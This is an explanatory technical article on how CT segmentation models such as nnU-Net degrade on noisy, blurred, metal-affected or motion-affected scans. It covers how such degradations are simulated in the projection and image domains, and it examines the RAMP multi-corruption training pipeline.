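# Training and testing CT segmentation models for degraded scans

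## Why can an accurate CT segmentation model fail on a degraded scan?

Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. Segmentation means marking which points in an image belong to which organ or lesion. A CT segmentation model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that does this automatically. Clinicians and researchers use the outlines to measure organs and tumours and to plan surgery and radiotherapy.

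CT segmentation models are accurate on good scans, but routine scans are often worse because a low radiation dose makes the image grainy, the patient moves, or a metal implant causes streaks. A real loss of image quality like these is called a degradation, while a corruption is a simulated one that a researcher applies to a clean image with a defined operation. In the preprint *Pre-Deployment Robustness Stress Testing for CT Segmentation Systems*, Kang, Chung and colleagues (2026) corrupted the test scans of a widely used model, and its average score fell from 0.874 to 0.610, where 1 is a perfect outline. Models fail on such scans partly because of how CT images are formed and partly because of what a network learns from them.

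### From X-rays to a grid of numbers

An X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the far side record how much of the beam gets through. For each slice of the body, a scanner takes about 700,000 measurements, from 1,000 angles and 700 detector channels, according to the University of Michigan's *X-Ray Computed Tomography*. A single measurement gives the total attenuation (weakening) of the beam along one line, but not where on the line it happened. These raw measurements make up the projection domain.

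Reconstruction turns the scanner's measurements into a picture, the image domain. In the classic method, filtered back-projection, a computer first filters each set of measurements to strengthen fine detail, then spreads the filtered values back along the lines they came from. The values from all the angles add up where the lines cross, giving a value for each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. Noise also occurs at fine scales, so the filter strengthens it along with the anatomy. *Smart Sensor Network Architecture with Machine Learning-Based Predictive Monitoring* lists noise and motion as the method's weak points.

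The scanner operator can change the reconstruction filter, which radiologists call the kernel. A smooth kernel reduces grain but softens edges, and a sharp one does the opposite. *Recommendations for Processing Head CT Data* shows slices from one subject under different kernels. The smoother kernel brings out contrast within the brain, while the sharper one is suited to viewing bone fractures but shows brain tissue poorly. A thicker slice also lowers noise but loses detail along the length of the body, because it averages over more tissue. Slice spacing varies considerably across training datasets, and is typically 1 mm in one public liver dataset and 5 mm in a spleen dataset.

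Software then converts the attenuation value $\mu$ of each voxel to Hounsfield units (HU), a scale with water at 0 and air at −1000:

$$\mathrm{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}}}$$

One unit is therefore a tenth of a percent of water's attenuation. Without injected contrast agent, liver is near 60 HU, kidney between about 20 and 45, and fat near −100. *FDG PET/CT*, a European guideline for tumour imaging, describes the result as a device-independent value. That is fair compared with MRI, whose intensities have no such physical scale, but it is only roughly true. *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification*, a study of lung patients, found that median readings rose by about 7.8 HU per millimetre of slice thickness and differed by up to 55 HU between kernels. Many of its medians are at or below the value for air, which is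 odd for lung tissue, so the study is better evidence that settings change the readings than of how much they change them.

A screen cannot usefully show the whole range of CT values from air to metal, so radiologists choose a display window. A common abdominal window is 350 HU wide and centred on 50 HU, so everything below −125 HU appears black and everything above 225 HU appears white. Segmentation software usually clips its input similarly before passing it to the network.

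### Segmentation models

Segmentation assigns a label to every voxel, such as liver, left kidney, tumour or background. Multiplying the number of liver voxels by the volume of one voxel gives the volume of the liver. In radiotherapy planning, the outlines determine which tissue should receive the dose and which should be spared. If a mask extends into a neighbouring organ or is missing entirely, the calculations that use it will be wrong.

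Most current models descend from U-Net, a network design from 2015. Its first half shrinks the image step by step, so that each unit draws on a wider area. Its second half restores the original resolution, and direct connections between the halves carry fine detail across. Thousands of variants followed. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, argued that most of the variants mattered less than careful configuration of the plain design. Their system, nnU-Net ("no new net"), measures properties of a dataset such as image size and voxel spacing, then uses fixed rules to set the preprocessing, the network's depth and the size of the image patches it works on. It trains up to three versions and keeps the best one or two by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test. nnU-Net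 set new best results on 29 of 49 target structures in public competitions and has been a standard baseline since.

nnU-Net also relies on data augmentation, the practice of altering training images at random so that the network rarely meets the same picture twice. Rotating or mirroring an image moves the anatomy, so the reference outline must move with it. Adding noise changes only the appearance, and the outline stays put. The default recipe that Isensee and colleagues describe already includes Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, changes of brightness and contrast, and simulated low resolution. A default nnU-Net is therefore no naive victim of the first grainy scan. The open question is whether such augmentation is strong and varied enough.

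### What a network loses when the image changes

In *ROOD-MRI*, Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022) define distribution shift broadly, as a difference between the characteristics of training data and test data. Kang and colleagues list scanners, acquisition protocols, kernels, slice thicknesses, contrast phases and dose settings as sources of shift in CT, and several of these may differ at once in a new hospital.

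Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce error on the training images, so the network can learn any pattern that predicts the labels in those images, even if the pattern doesn't hold in other scans. Organ shape and position are fairly stable across scans. Intensity and fine texture are easier to learn, because a small filter at the start of the network can detect them, but they are also much more easily altered when a scan is degraded.

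One possible cause is a shift in intensity. For most kinds of image, nnU-Net rescales each image by its own mean and standard deviation. For CT, it applies the same fixed rescaling to every scan, because Hounsfield values reflect physical properties of tissue and Isensee and colleagues wanted to keep that information. This is sensible when scans are well calibrated. But if a scan reads 30 HU too high throughout, per-image rescaling would remove the offset, while the fixed rescaling passes it on to the network, so a kidney appears as bright as a liver normally is.

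Noise can obscure the difference between two organs without removing it from the scan. If liver averages 60 HU and kidney 35, noise with a standard deviation of 30 HU makes single voxels of the two organs nearly impossible to tell apart, but averaging over 100 voxels would cut the noise to 3 HU if the errors were independent. In real CT, neighbouring errors are correlated, so the gain is smaller. A radiologist can still see the organ, and a network could in principle learn to average more widely, but training on clean images does little to teach it to. Blur and thick slices destroy information, and small structures are affected first. Isensee and colleagues warn that shrinking an image may cause errors when the target is very small or "characterized by its texture". Shrinking also removes fine detail.

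Kang and colleagues connect such failures to research on shortcut learning, in which models do well on standard benchmarks by relying on cues that fail under harder conditions. This explanation is plausible for CT segmentation but not proven, because a fall in accuracy under noise could result from lost texture cues, shifted intensities, or both.

### The Dice score

Measuring the fall requires a score, and the usual one is Dice. If $A$ is the set of voxels in the reference outline and $B$ the set in the prediction, then

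$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where the bars count voxels. The score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that share nothing. Suppose an expert marks 100,000 voxels as liver, a model marks 90,000, and 85,000 belong to both. The score is 170,000 / 190,000, or 0.895. In terms of errors, the model has missed 15,000 voxels and wrongly added 5,000. An equivalent formula is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), with TP for voxels correctly marked, FP for those wrongly added and FN for those missed. (*ROOD-MRI* misprints the last term as TN, the correctly ignored background, which would drag almost any score towards zero.)

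A Dice score gives little information about the kind of error. The model above underestimates the liver's volume by 10%. Another model could mark the correct total of 100,000 voxels, with 89,500 of them in the right place, and also score 0.895 with no volume error. The score also depends on the structure's size. Shifting a cube 50 voxels wide by one voxel along one axis gives a Dice score of 0.98, but the same shift gives 0.90 for a cube 10 voxels wide. Equal drops in Dice on a liver and a small tumour therefore do not mean that the boundary has moved equally far.

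### Corruptions, adversarial examples and new patients

Writers on robustness use the word for at least three different problems. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate two of them formally. For a model $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a collection $C$ of corruptions, corruption robustness is the average accuracy

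$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that remains under the worst small change $\delta$ an attacker could tailor to that model:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

where $b$ limits the size of the change. An adversarial example can look untouched to a human eye and still fool the network. A corruption such as noise or blur is often plain to see, and it takes no account of the model. Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, set adversarial examples aside on the ground that a deliberate attack is unlikely in medical imaging. That is a judgement about motive, and a reasonable one where the worry is a low dose or a restless patient. It does mean that a good result under corruption is no evidence of safety against attack,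 even when a study reports a "worst case", since that is normally the worst on a fixed list.

A model may also get a sharp scan wrong if the patient differs from those in its training set. The patient may be a child, have lost part of an organ to surgery, or have a disease the training set did not include. Highton and colleagues count demographic shift as part of robustness, alongside shifts in acquisition protocol and artefacts, but they simulate only faults in image acquisition. Adding noise to a scan does not change the anatomy, so the expert's original outline remains valid for every corrupted copy and no new outline is needed. But because the anatomy stays the same, corruption testing is limited in what it can reveal about new patients.

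### Where corruption testing came from

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C set the pattern for testing image classifiers on corrupted photographs. It applies 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, fog and JPEG compression, at five severity levels each, to the validation images of a standard object-recognition dataset. They asked researchers not to train on those corruptions because they wanted to measure how models cope with unfamiliar ones. On clean images, error fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with ResNet-50, a later classifier. ResNet-50 was also more accurate on corrupted images, but corruption added almost as much error as it had for AlexNet.

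Corruptions such as fog do not occur in a scanner, so medical imaging needed its own set. For brain MRI, Boone and colleagues chose 11 transformations, including noise, uneven intensity, reduced resolution and motion artefacts. They kept the five severity levels but scored segmentation rather than object recognition. They set the levels by eye and from experience because they had no measurements of how much real sites differ. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applied the approach to 12 datasets and nine kinds of image, including abdominal CT. The task was classifying small images, so the scores do not transfer to organ segmentation, but they show that models with almost the same accuracy on clean images can differ on corrupted ones. AlexNet and a vision transformer had balanced accuracies of 78.7% and 78.9% on clean images, and 62.9% and 72.0% on corrupted ones.

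For CT segmentation, Highton and colleagues simulate noise, metal artefacts and patient motion with a model of the scanning process. Kang and colleagues alter the finished, rescaled image, which is closer to the ImageNet-C approach.

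## What degrades a CT scan, and how closely can it be simulated?

The quicker way to simulate a poor CT scan is to alter the finished image, for instance by adding a random number to every voxel. The slower way is to compute X-ray measurements that could have produced the image, alter them, and reconstruct the image. Back-projection spreads each altered measurement along a line through the body, so an error in the measurements usually looks quite different from one added directly to the image.

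Taifour, Tliba and colleagues (2026), in *CT-DegradBench*, take the slower way. Their benchmark starts from 2,378 slices from ten patients and covers noise, blur, streaks, missing projections and metal, each at four severity levels. They convert each voxel's Hounsfield value back to an attenuation $\mu$, then add up the attenuation along parallel lines at every angle:

$$s = \mathcal{R}(\mu)$$

The operation $\mathcal{R}$ is the Radon transform, and its result $s$, the full set of line sums, is the sinogram. After corrupting the scan, they reconstruct an image with filtered back-projection. The geometry is simpler than that of a real scanner, which sends out a fan of rays and usually moves along the body in a spiral. Highton and colleagues simulate a fan, with an assumed angle of 60° and 1,500 detectors. They also remove the original noise from each scan before projecting it, so that the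 corrupted copy doesn't carry the old noise as well as the new, though denoising may also remove some fine anatomy.

### Noise

X-ray photons arrive at a detector at random. If the expected number is $N$, the actual count varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$, so the relative error is $1/\sqrt{N}$ and grows as fewer photons get through. Highton and colleagues take water's attenuation as 0.18 per centimetre. At that value, 20 cm of water lets through 2.7% of the beam, so about 27,000 of every million photons sent towards a detector would arrive, with a relative error of 0.6%. Only 0.07% would get through 40 cm, or about 750 photons, with a relative error of 3.7%. This is why noise is worst across the shoulders and pelvis and towards the middle of the body. Detector electronics add roughly constant noise, which matters mainly when the photon count is low.

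Taifour and colleagues simulate both sources:

$$K \sim \mathrm{Poisson}\left(\alpha I_0 e^{-s}\right), \qquad K' = K + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad s_{\text{noisy}} = -\log\left(\frac{K' + \delta}{\alpha I_0}\right)$$

Here $I_0$ is the number of photons sent towards each detector, $\alpha$ sets the dose, and $e^{-s}$ is the share that passes through the body. The Poisson draw gives the photon count and the Gaussian term adds the electronic noise. The small constant $\delta$ keeps the logarithm away from zero. To set the severity level, they then multiply the noise itself by a factor $\gamma$ of 1, 2, 2.5 or 4:

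$$s_{\text{noisy}}^{\gamma} = s + \gamma\,(s_{\text{noisy}} - s)$$

If photon statistics were the only source of noise, quadrupling the noise would correspond to cutting the dose to a sixteenth. But multiplying the noise only approximates a truly low-dose scan, where the logarithm of a small random count is skewed and electronic noise makes up a larger share of the total. To approximate such scans more closely, *Efficient Noise Context-Aware Representation for Low-Dose CT Denoising* (2026) replaces the usual Gaussian approximation with a Cornish-Fisher expansion, which corrects for skew.

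Published noise formulas need checking before reuse. The formula printed in Highton and colleagues' paper adds a photon count to a line sum, which is a different quantity. *SinoSynth* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) simulates cone-beam CT, which is common in radiotherapy rooms, and bases the Poisson draw on the line sum rather than on the number of photons that reach the detector. Under that formula, doubling the thickness of water from 20 to 40 cm would multiply the noise by 1.4, whereas the physics above gives a factor of 6.

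A far simpler way to imitate noise is to work in the image domain and add an independent Gaussian random number to each voxel. Kang and colleagues do this in RAMP (Robustness via Augmented Multi-corruption Pipeline), their training method, which applies several randomly chosen corruptions to most training images.

Highton and colleagues found that the most common noise level in a public set of lung scans was 4 HU. *Evaluation of Radiation Dose and Image Quality in Clinical Routine Protocols* cites measurements of 3.5 to 5.7 HU across scanners and protocols. Noisier scans are also in use. In *Evaluation of Image Noise from Computed Tomography in an Organ-Specific Anthropomorphic Phantom*, McCullum, Zarei and colleagues (2026) scanned an artificial torso at "noise index" settings from 5 to 30. The noise index roughly equals the standard deviation in HU at the centre of a uniform test object.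 Their slices were 5 mm thick. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of slice thickness, so 1 mm slices from the same scans would have about 11 to 67 HU of noise.

### The texture of noise

Two images can have the same standard deviation and still look different, because noise has a grain as well as a strength. The noise power spectrum describes that grain. *Unpaired Deep Learning Synthesis of Photon-Counting CT Material Basis Maps* (2026) computes it from a 60 × 60 pixel patch of liver by subtracting the patch's mean and taking a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, which splits the remainder into waves of different fineness:

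$$\mathrm{NPS}(f_x, f_y) = \frac{1}{N_x N_y}\left|\mathcal{F}\{I(x,y) - \bar{I}\}\right|^2$$

The result gives the strength of the noise at each spatial frequency. For CT noise this spectrum has a hump, whereas independent errors in each voxel would make it flat on average. The hump arises because the reconstruction filter weakens slow variations and strengthens fine ones, while detector blur and a smooth kernel remove the very finest. On the two scanner models compared in *Quantitation of clinical feedback on image quality differences*, the peak lay near 3 cycles per centimetre, so the grain repeats about every 3.3 mm, or nearly five voxels if a voxel is 0.7 mm wide. Neighbouring voxels therefore tend to have errors of the same sign. The peak does not fully describe the spectrum, and Oostveen, Boedeker and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual thresholds for differences in CT noise texture*,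 add a second number for how steeply the spectrum falls beyond it.

The difference could considerably affect a segmentation network. Small filters remove much of the independent noise, but grains several voxels wide remain and can resemble small, faint structures. *Development and validation of the effective CNR analysis method* notes that noise texture affects human readers' detection of low-contrast lesions.

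The texture of CT noise can be reproduced without simulating a scanner. *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness* (2023) scanned the same object repeatedly and subtracted the average image, which left only noise. Because CT noise varies across the image, the study estimated a spectrum for each patch and filtered independent noise with the square root of that spectrum. It then blended the overlapping patches into a full noise image. The method requires repeated scans, which nobody would perform on a patient for this purpose.

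Projection-domain simulation produces correlated noise automatically, but it still needs tuning. Highton and colleagues adjust the photon flux, electronic noise and number of angles until the simulated spectrum matches the noise in the original scan, patch by patch over a 10 × 10 grid. *DIRECT-Net* (2020) applies a five-element Gaussian filter along the detector to match the simulated spectrum to measured ones.

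These simulation methods work best for filtered back-projection, but many current scanners use iterative or deep-learning reconstruction. Both suppress noise non-linearly, and at low doses iterative reconstruction can make the remaining noise look blocky. A simulator that ends in filtered back-projection will not reproduce that texture.

### Matching noise to a dose

Where a low-dose and a full-dose image of the same patient exist, the difference between them is a ready-made noise image. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics*, use such pairs to produce chest scans at any chosen dose. They assume that noise variance is inversely proportional to dose. If the full-dose variance is $\sigma^2$, the variance at a fraction $D$ of the dose is $\sigma^2/D$, and the amount to add is $(1/D - 1)\sigma^2$. The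 noise image already has that variance for the low dose $D_{\text{low}}$, so to reach a target dose $D_{\text{target}}$ one multiplies it by

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{1/D_{\text{target}} - 1}{1/D_{\text{low}} - 1}}$$

and adds it to the full-dose image. Their low-dose images are at 10%, which makes the lower term 9. For a 25% dose, close to that of lung cancer screening, the upper term is 3 and $a$ is 0.58. For a 3% dose, roughly that of a chest X-ray, the upper term is 32.3 and $a$ is 1.90.

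The method keeps the grain of the noise and its variation across the body, and it needs no scanner model. However, any errors in the noise image carry over into the result. The 10% images in this dataset are simulations, not second scans of the patients. Li and colleagues say the method probably underestimates electronic noise at very low doses. They also treat the noise as having a mean of zero, yet they had to correct for a dose-dependent shift in organ HU. Any value of $a$ above 1 is an extrapolation, and scaling up the noise of a 10% scan cannot create streaks that appear only at 3%.

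Noise variance is also less reliably inversely proportional to dose on scanners with newer reconstruction methods. In theory, cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise. Combining the curves that McCullum and colleagues fitted to their phantom scans suggests that the same cut raises noise by a factor of only about 1.6 with iterative reconstruction and 1.5 with deep-learning reconstruction. These are rough figures from one scanner.

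### Loss of resolution

Each detector element averages the X-rays that reach it across its width, which blurs the image. The X-ray source adds blur because it is a small area rather than a point, and a larger source adds more. On the scanner that McCullum and colleagues used, the source area grew automatically at the two highest-dose settings, so the least noisy scan is not necessarily the sharpest. Smooth reconstruction kernels and thick slices also add blur. Blur softens edges and makes small structures harder to distinguish from their surroundings.

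Taifour and colleagues smooth the sinogram along the detector axis with a one-dimensional Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, the same at every angle, and then reconstruct:

$$s_{\text{blur}} = G_\sigma * s, \qquad \sigma \in \{0.8, 1, 1.5, 2.5\}$$

For parallel rays, applying a Gaussian blur to the projections is equivalent to blurring the slice, because a Gaussian-blurred slice has Gaussian-blurred projections. Simulating the blur on the reconstructed image therefore loses almost no accuracy within a slice.

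Simulated blur can be inaccurate between slices. RAMP blurs by the same number of voxels in all three directions. In a scan like McCullum's, with voxels 0.68 mm wide and 5 mm tall, a two-voxel blur covers 1.4 mm across the body and 10 mm along it, unless the software first resamples the volume to even spacing. The order of blur and noise also affects the result. CT-DegradBench adds noise after blur, so the noise stays grainy. RAMP draws its corruptions at random, and when blur follows noise, it smooths the noise as well.

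### Contrast and intensity shift

A scanner's calibration can drift, which shifts all readings up or down and brightens or darkens the whole image. Changing the tube voltage changes the photon energies, which affects the readings for iodine and bone far more than those for fat or muscle. Injected contrast agent reaches different organs at different times, so scanning a little early or late changes which organs look bright. A loss of contrast makes neighbouring organs hard to tell apart.

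In the image domain, adding a constant imitates a brightness shift, and blending towards the average brightness imitates a change in contrast. RAMP adds or subtracts 0.05 to 0.40 on its 0 to 1 scale, which would be 20 to 160 HU if the scale covered 400 HU. *Evaluation of Radiation Dose and Image Quality in Clinical Routine Protocols* gives the American College of Radiology's limits as 7 HU either way at the centre of a test object and 5 HU of non-uniformity. Patient scans vary more than a test object, as the kernel differences of up to 55 HU in the emphysema study suggest, but most of RAMP's range is still well beyond a calibration error.

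RAMP's contrast operator blends an image 10% to 60% of the way towards its mean. At 60%, a 25 HU difference between liver and kidney shrinks to 10 HU. The blend shrinks every other difference in the image by the same proportion, so it is closer to a change of display window than to a badly timed injection, which changes the kidneys a great deal and fat hardly at all.

CT-DegradBench includes neither shift nor contrast. Simulating a new tube voltage faithfully would require knowing the material in each voxel. One finished image is not enough to identify it, because dilute iodine and thin bone can have the same HU value.

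### Metal

A metal implant stops so many photons that the detectors behind it record mostly noise, an effect called photon starvation. It also absorbs low-energy photons more readily than high-energy ones, so the surviving beam is more penetrating than the reconstruction assumes, an effect called beam hardening. *State-of-the-Art Imaging Techniques in Metastatic Spinal Cord Compression* reports that photon starvation causes streaks along the direction of greatest attenuation, and that beam hardening causes dark streaks around the implant. Scattered X-rays add to both kinds of streak.

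No simple operation on the finished image gives a convincing version of these streaks, and RAMP has no metal corruption. Taifour and colleagues replace part of the attenuation map with metal before projecting it:

$$\mu_{\text{metal}}(\mathbf{x}) = \big(1 - m(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mu(\mathbf{x}) + m(\mathbf{x})\,\mu_{\text{metal}}$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the implant and 0 elsewhere, and a larger mask means a higher severity level. The printed equations treat the beam as having a single energy. Without noise, the line sums therefore agree exactly, and filtered back-projection can recover the slice with the metal in place, apart from errors due to limited sampling. Beam hardening cannot occur, although Taifour and colleagues name it as a mechanism in one of their mixtures. The metal severity levels also seem to differ little in their measurements. SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical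 to the original, falls from 0.853 at the mildest metal level to 0.822 at the most severe, compared with a fall from 0.923 to 0.727 for missing projections.

Highton and colleagues place a steel cylinder of 20,000 HU at the brightest point in the spine and widen it to increase the severity. With a radius of 2.5 mm, the simulated streaks resembled those of a real implant in the lung dataset. Pang and colleagues go further and model the energies. Their line sum is

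$$s = -\ln \int I_0(E)\,\exp\left(-\int \mu(t)\,\frac{m_E}{m_{E_0}}\,dt\right)dE$$

where $m_E$ is the attenuation per unit mass at energy $E$, $E_0$ is a reference energy, and the range is 20 to 120 keV. They put randomly shaped pieces of metal in the bones and give the metal its own attenuation at each energy, which allows beam hardening to appear. The model is for cone-beam CT, but the physics of the beam is the same.

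### Motion, streaks and missing projections

If a patient moves during a scan, the early and late projections show the body in different positions. Combining them in reconstruction produces an image with streaks and softened or doubled edges. A simulation can reproduce this by projecting the body in one position for some angles and in another for the rest.

None of the simulations here quite reproduces a patient moving while a slice is being scanned, when different angles capture the body in different positions. Pang and colleagues blend a slice with a slightly deformed copy, rotated by up to 3°, then blur and project the blend, so every angle is a projection of the same image. Highton and colleagues rotate all slices above or below a chosen level, by 10° in one series of tests. This creates a step in the anatomy, as if the patient had moved between slices and held still during each. RAMP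 smooths the image along one randomly chosen axis, which softens edges but produces no step, doubling or streaks.

Streaks can also come from a bad measurement or a very dense path through the body. One faulty measurement becomes a line across the image, while a detector element that is faulty at every angle becomes a ring. To study streaks apart from noise, Taifour and colleagues add a fixed amount $\Delta L$ (0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the severity level) to selected parts of the sinogram:

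$$s_{\text{streak}} = s + \Delta L \cdot M$$

The mask $M$ marks the affected measurements. Adding 0.25 to a measurement is equivalent to losing 22% of the photons that would have arrived, and adding 2 is equivalent to losing 86%. This reproduces the look of a streak but not its cause. RAMP instead brightens or darkens 15% of the slices along a random axis, which produces flat bands. The bands look little like the streaks around a hip implant. They are a little closer to zebra artefacts, the alternating bright and dark stripes that Pang and colleagues attribute to interpolation in spiral scanning.

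With too few projections, the back-projected lines no longer cancel out between angles, and fine streaks spread from sharp edges. This is aliasing. Taifour and colleagues keep only $N$ of the viewing angles:

$$s_N = \mathcal{R}_{\Theta_N}(\mu), \qquad N \in \{180, 90, 60, 45\}$$

where $\Theta_N$ is the remaining set. This is the most direct of their simulations, since leaving out angles is exactly what a sparse-view scanner does. But an ordinary scan uses about 1,000 angles, so even the mildest level is far from routine practice. RAMP has no equivalent. Shrinking and enlarging an image removes detail but does not add these streaks.

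### Degradations in combination

A low dose given to a patient with a hip replacement produces noise and metal streaks together. CT-DegradBench therefore includes five mixtures, each of which Taifour and colleagues tie to a clinical situation:

| Mixture | Situation |
|---|---|
| Blur + noise | Low dose and limited detector resolution |
| Streaks + noise | Too few photons through shoulders or pelvis |
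| Metal + noise | Low tube current and an implant, such as a hip prosthesis |
| Aliasing + noise | Fast or sparse-view scan at low dose |
| Metal + blur + noise | Implant in a low-dose scan with reduced sharpness |

The components of each mixture have similar severity levels, so a mild degradation is not combined with an extreme one. Together, they can damage a scan much more than either does alone. At the highest level, SSIM is 0.564 for noise alone, 0.822 for metal alone, and 0.383 for both. The list includes plausible mixtures, without estimates of how often each occurs in hospitals.

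### How clinical are RAMP's corruptions?

Several of the 13 corruptions come from other kinds of imaging, although Kang and colleagues call their augmentation "clinically motivated" in the preprint's title. Highton and colleagues associate Rician noise with MRI and speckle with ultrasound, and list an uneven illumination field among the corruptions in Boone and colleagues' MRI benchmark. *Augmenting Medical Imaging* (2023) attributes speckle to coherent imaging, in which reflected waves interfere with one another.

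The objections to ghosting and salt-and-pepper noise are inferred from how the images form. MRI records spatial frequencies one after another, so regular motion such as breathing can produce evenly spaced copies of the anatomy. CT does not encode position this way. Salt-and-pepper noise sets scattered voxels to pure black or white. A CT detector can give a wildly inaccurate reading, but back-projection would turn it into a streak or ring rather than an isolated voxel.

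| RAMP corruption | Setting | Nearest CT degradation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | SD 0.02–0.20 | Low dose | Right cause, wrong texture |
| Isotropic blur | SD 0.5–2.5 | Smooth kernel, detector blur | Close within a slice |
| Rician-like noise | SD 0.02–0.20 | None | MRI noise |
| Directional motion blur | SD 0.5–3.0 | Patient motion | Softening only |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 2–20% of voxels | None after reconstruction | Poor (inference) |
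| Speckle noise | SD 0.02–0.20 | None | Ultrasound noise |
| Bias field | Strength 0.10–0.60 | Shading from beam hardening | MRI form, very strong |
| Ghosting-like artefact | 2–4 copies, intensity 0.10–0.40 | Doubled edges from motion | Loose; typical of MRI (inference) |
| Intensity shift | ±0.05–0.40 | Calibration or kernel difference | Right kind, often too large |
| Contrast reduction | 10–60% blend to mean | Weak contrast enhancement | Partial; ignores tissue type |
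| Resolution degradation | Factor 1.5–3.0 | Thick slices, large voxels | Fairly close |
| Stripe artefact | 15% of slices, strength 0.10–0.60 | Bands in spiral scans | Loose |
| Compound corruption | Level 0.03–0.15 | Low dose with blur and shading | Partial |

On this reading, the phrase fits about half the list. The two clearest omissions are metal and missing projections. Kang and colleagues themselves name metal implants among the things synthetic corruptions reproduce poorly.

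Of the borrowed corruptions, Rician noise is easier to justify than the bias field. Rician noise is almost the same as Gaussian noise in tissue well above the bottom of the intensity range, and differs mainly in dark areas, which it brightens. The bias field multiplies the image by a smoothly varying factor, which could reach 1.8 at a full strength of 0.60. With a display range of −125 to 225 HU, liver at 60 HU would then appear as about 212 HU.

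That calculation needs a range, and Kang and colleagues don't give theirs. They clip each scan to a "task-appropriate" interval and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A noise level of 0.20 is therefore 80 HU if the interval is 400 HU wide, but 400 HU if it is 2,000 HU wide. If the clean scan has 10 HU of noise, the inverse relation between dose and variance puts the first case at about 1.5% of the original dose, which is already extreme, and the second at about 0.06%, which would barely produce an image. RAMP's severity levels can't be converted to doses without the range.

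An unrealistic corruption may still be useful in training if it stops a network from relying on fragile detail. Highton and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Omigbodun and colleagues in which physics-based CT noise was no better than plain Gaussian noise for training a lung nodule classifier. Pang and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a network to clean up cone-beam scans of the head and neck. The average error was 32.7 HU with their projection-domain simulation, against 51.5 HU with random changes of brightness, contrast and sharpness. Their simulation also varied the scanner geometry and included more kinds of artefact, so variety may explain part of the gain. Neither study was about organ segmentation, and it remains unclear how much realism helps in training. Realism matters more in testing, because a hospital that wants to know how a model will handle its low-dose scans cannot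 learn much from a Dice score under Rician noise.

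## How does multi-corruption training work?

RAMP usually applies several degradations to the same image, unlike most earlier augmentation recipes. Kang and colleagues chose this because a poor clinical scan often has more than one fault.

### RAMP step by step

RAMP starts with a CT volume $x$ and its label map $y$, which gives each voxel a whole number standing for an organ or for background. It clips the volume to a range of Hounsfield units and rescales that range to run from 0 to 1. All later steps work on this scale, and RAMP clips the values to it again after every intensity change or corruption. The image then goes through three stages:

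1. In the spatial stage, RAMP flips the volume along each of its three axes with a probability of 0.50, and with a probability of 0.15 it bends the anatomy slightly.
2. In the intensity stage, it runs through five changes of brightness, contrast and sharpness, each with its own probability.
3. In the corruption stage, with a probability of 0.85, it picks two, three or four of the 13 corruptions at random and applies them one after another. It never picks the same one twice for an image, and it draws the strength of each from a continuous range.

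In symbols, with $s$ for the spatial step, $i$ for the intensity changes and $c_{j_1}$ to $c_{j_k}$ for the chosen corruptions,

$$\tilde{x} = c_{j_k} \circ \cdots \circ c_{j_1} \circ i \circ s(x), \qquad \tilde{y} = s(y)$$

The circles mean "after", so the formula runs from right to left.

| Stage | Operation | Chance | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Flip | 50% per axis | Same flip for image and labels |
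| Spatial | Elastic deformation | 15% | Strength 80, smoothing SD 10 |
| Intensity | Two gamma curves | 45% | Exponents 0.60–1.60 and 0.70–1.30 |
| Intensity | Window shift | 45% | Centre ±0.15, width × 0.70–1.30 |
| Intensity | Histogram warp | 40% | Cubic polynomial, coefficient SD 0.20 |
| Intensity | Local contrast | 35% | 4 × 4 × 4 blocks, blend up to 0.35 |
| Intensity | Sharpening | 30% | Blur SD 0.5–2.5, strength 0.2–1.5 |
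| Corruption | Two to four of 13 operators | 85% | For example, noise SD 0.02–0.20, blur SD 0.5–2.5 voxels |

A gamma curve raises every value to a power. Applying two powers in a row is the same as applying their product, so the combined exponent runs from 0.42 to 2.08, and a mid-grey of 0.50 can become anything from 0.75 to 0.24. The histogram warp is a more flexible curve of the same sort. Its polynomial has only positive coefficients, so it always rises, and a tissue that was brighter than its neighbour stays brighter.

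The window shift only partly imitates a different display window. Changing the window on a raw scan can bring bone or lung detail back into view, but RAMP has already clipped the scan, so anything outside the first window is lost. The local contrast step normalises each block of the volume separately and blends the result with the original. Sharpening subtracts a blurred copy from the image to isolate the fine detail, then adds that detail back, multiplied by the strength setting. This also amplifies the scan's own noise. At a strength of 1.5, the finest noise becomes about 2.5 times as strong, much as it would under a sharp reconstruction kernel.

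The elastic deformation may barely change the images. The software smooths a field of random displacements and, in the usual scheme, multiplies it by the strength. If the displacements start as independent random numbers between −1 and 1, smoothing them over 10 voxels in three dimensions cancels nearly all of the movement. Even after multiplication by 80, a typical shift is about 0.2 voxels along each axis. The flips change the images far more, because half of all images receive an odd number of flips and show mirror-image anatomy, which repositioning the patient could not produce. Kang and colleagues call the spatial stage "anatomically constrained", which describes the elastic deformation better than the flips.

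### Why the labels follow only the spatial step

RAMP flips and bends the label map along with the image, but leaves the label map unchanged when only the image's appearance changes. The network therefore has to recover the clean scan's outline from a damaged image.

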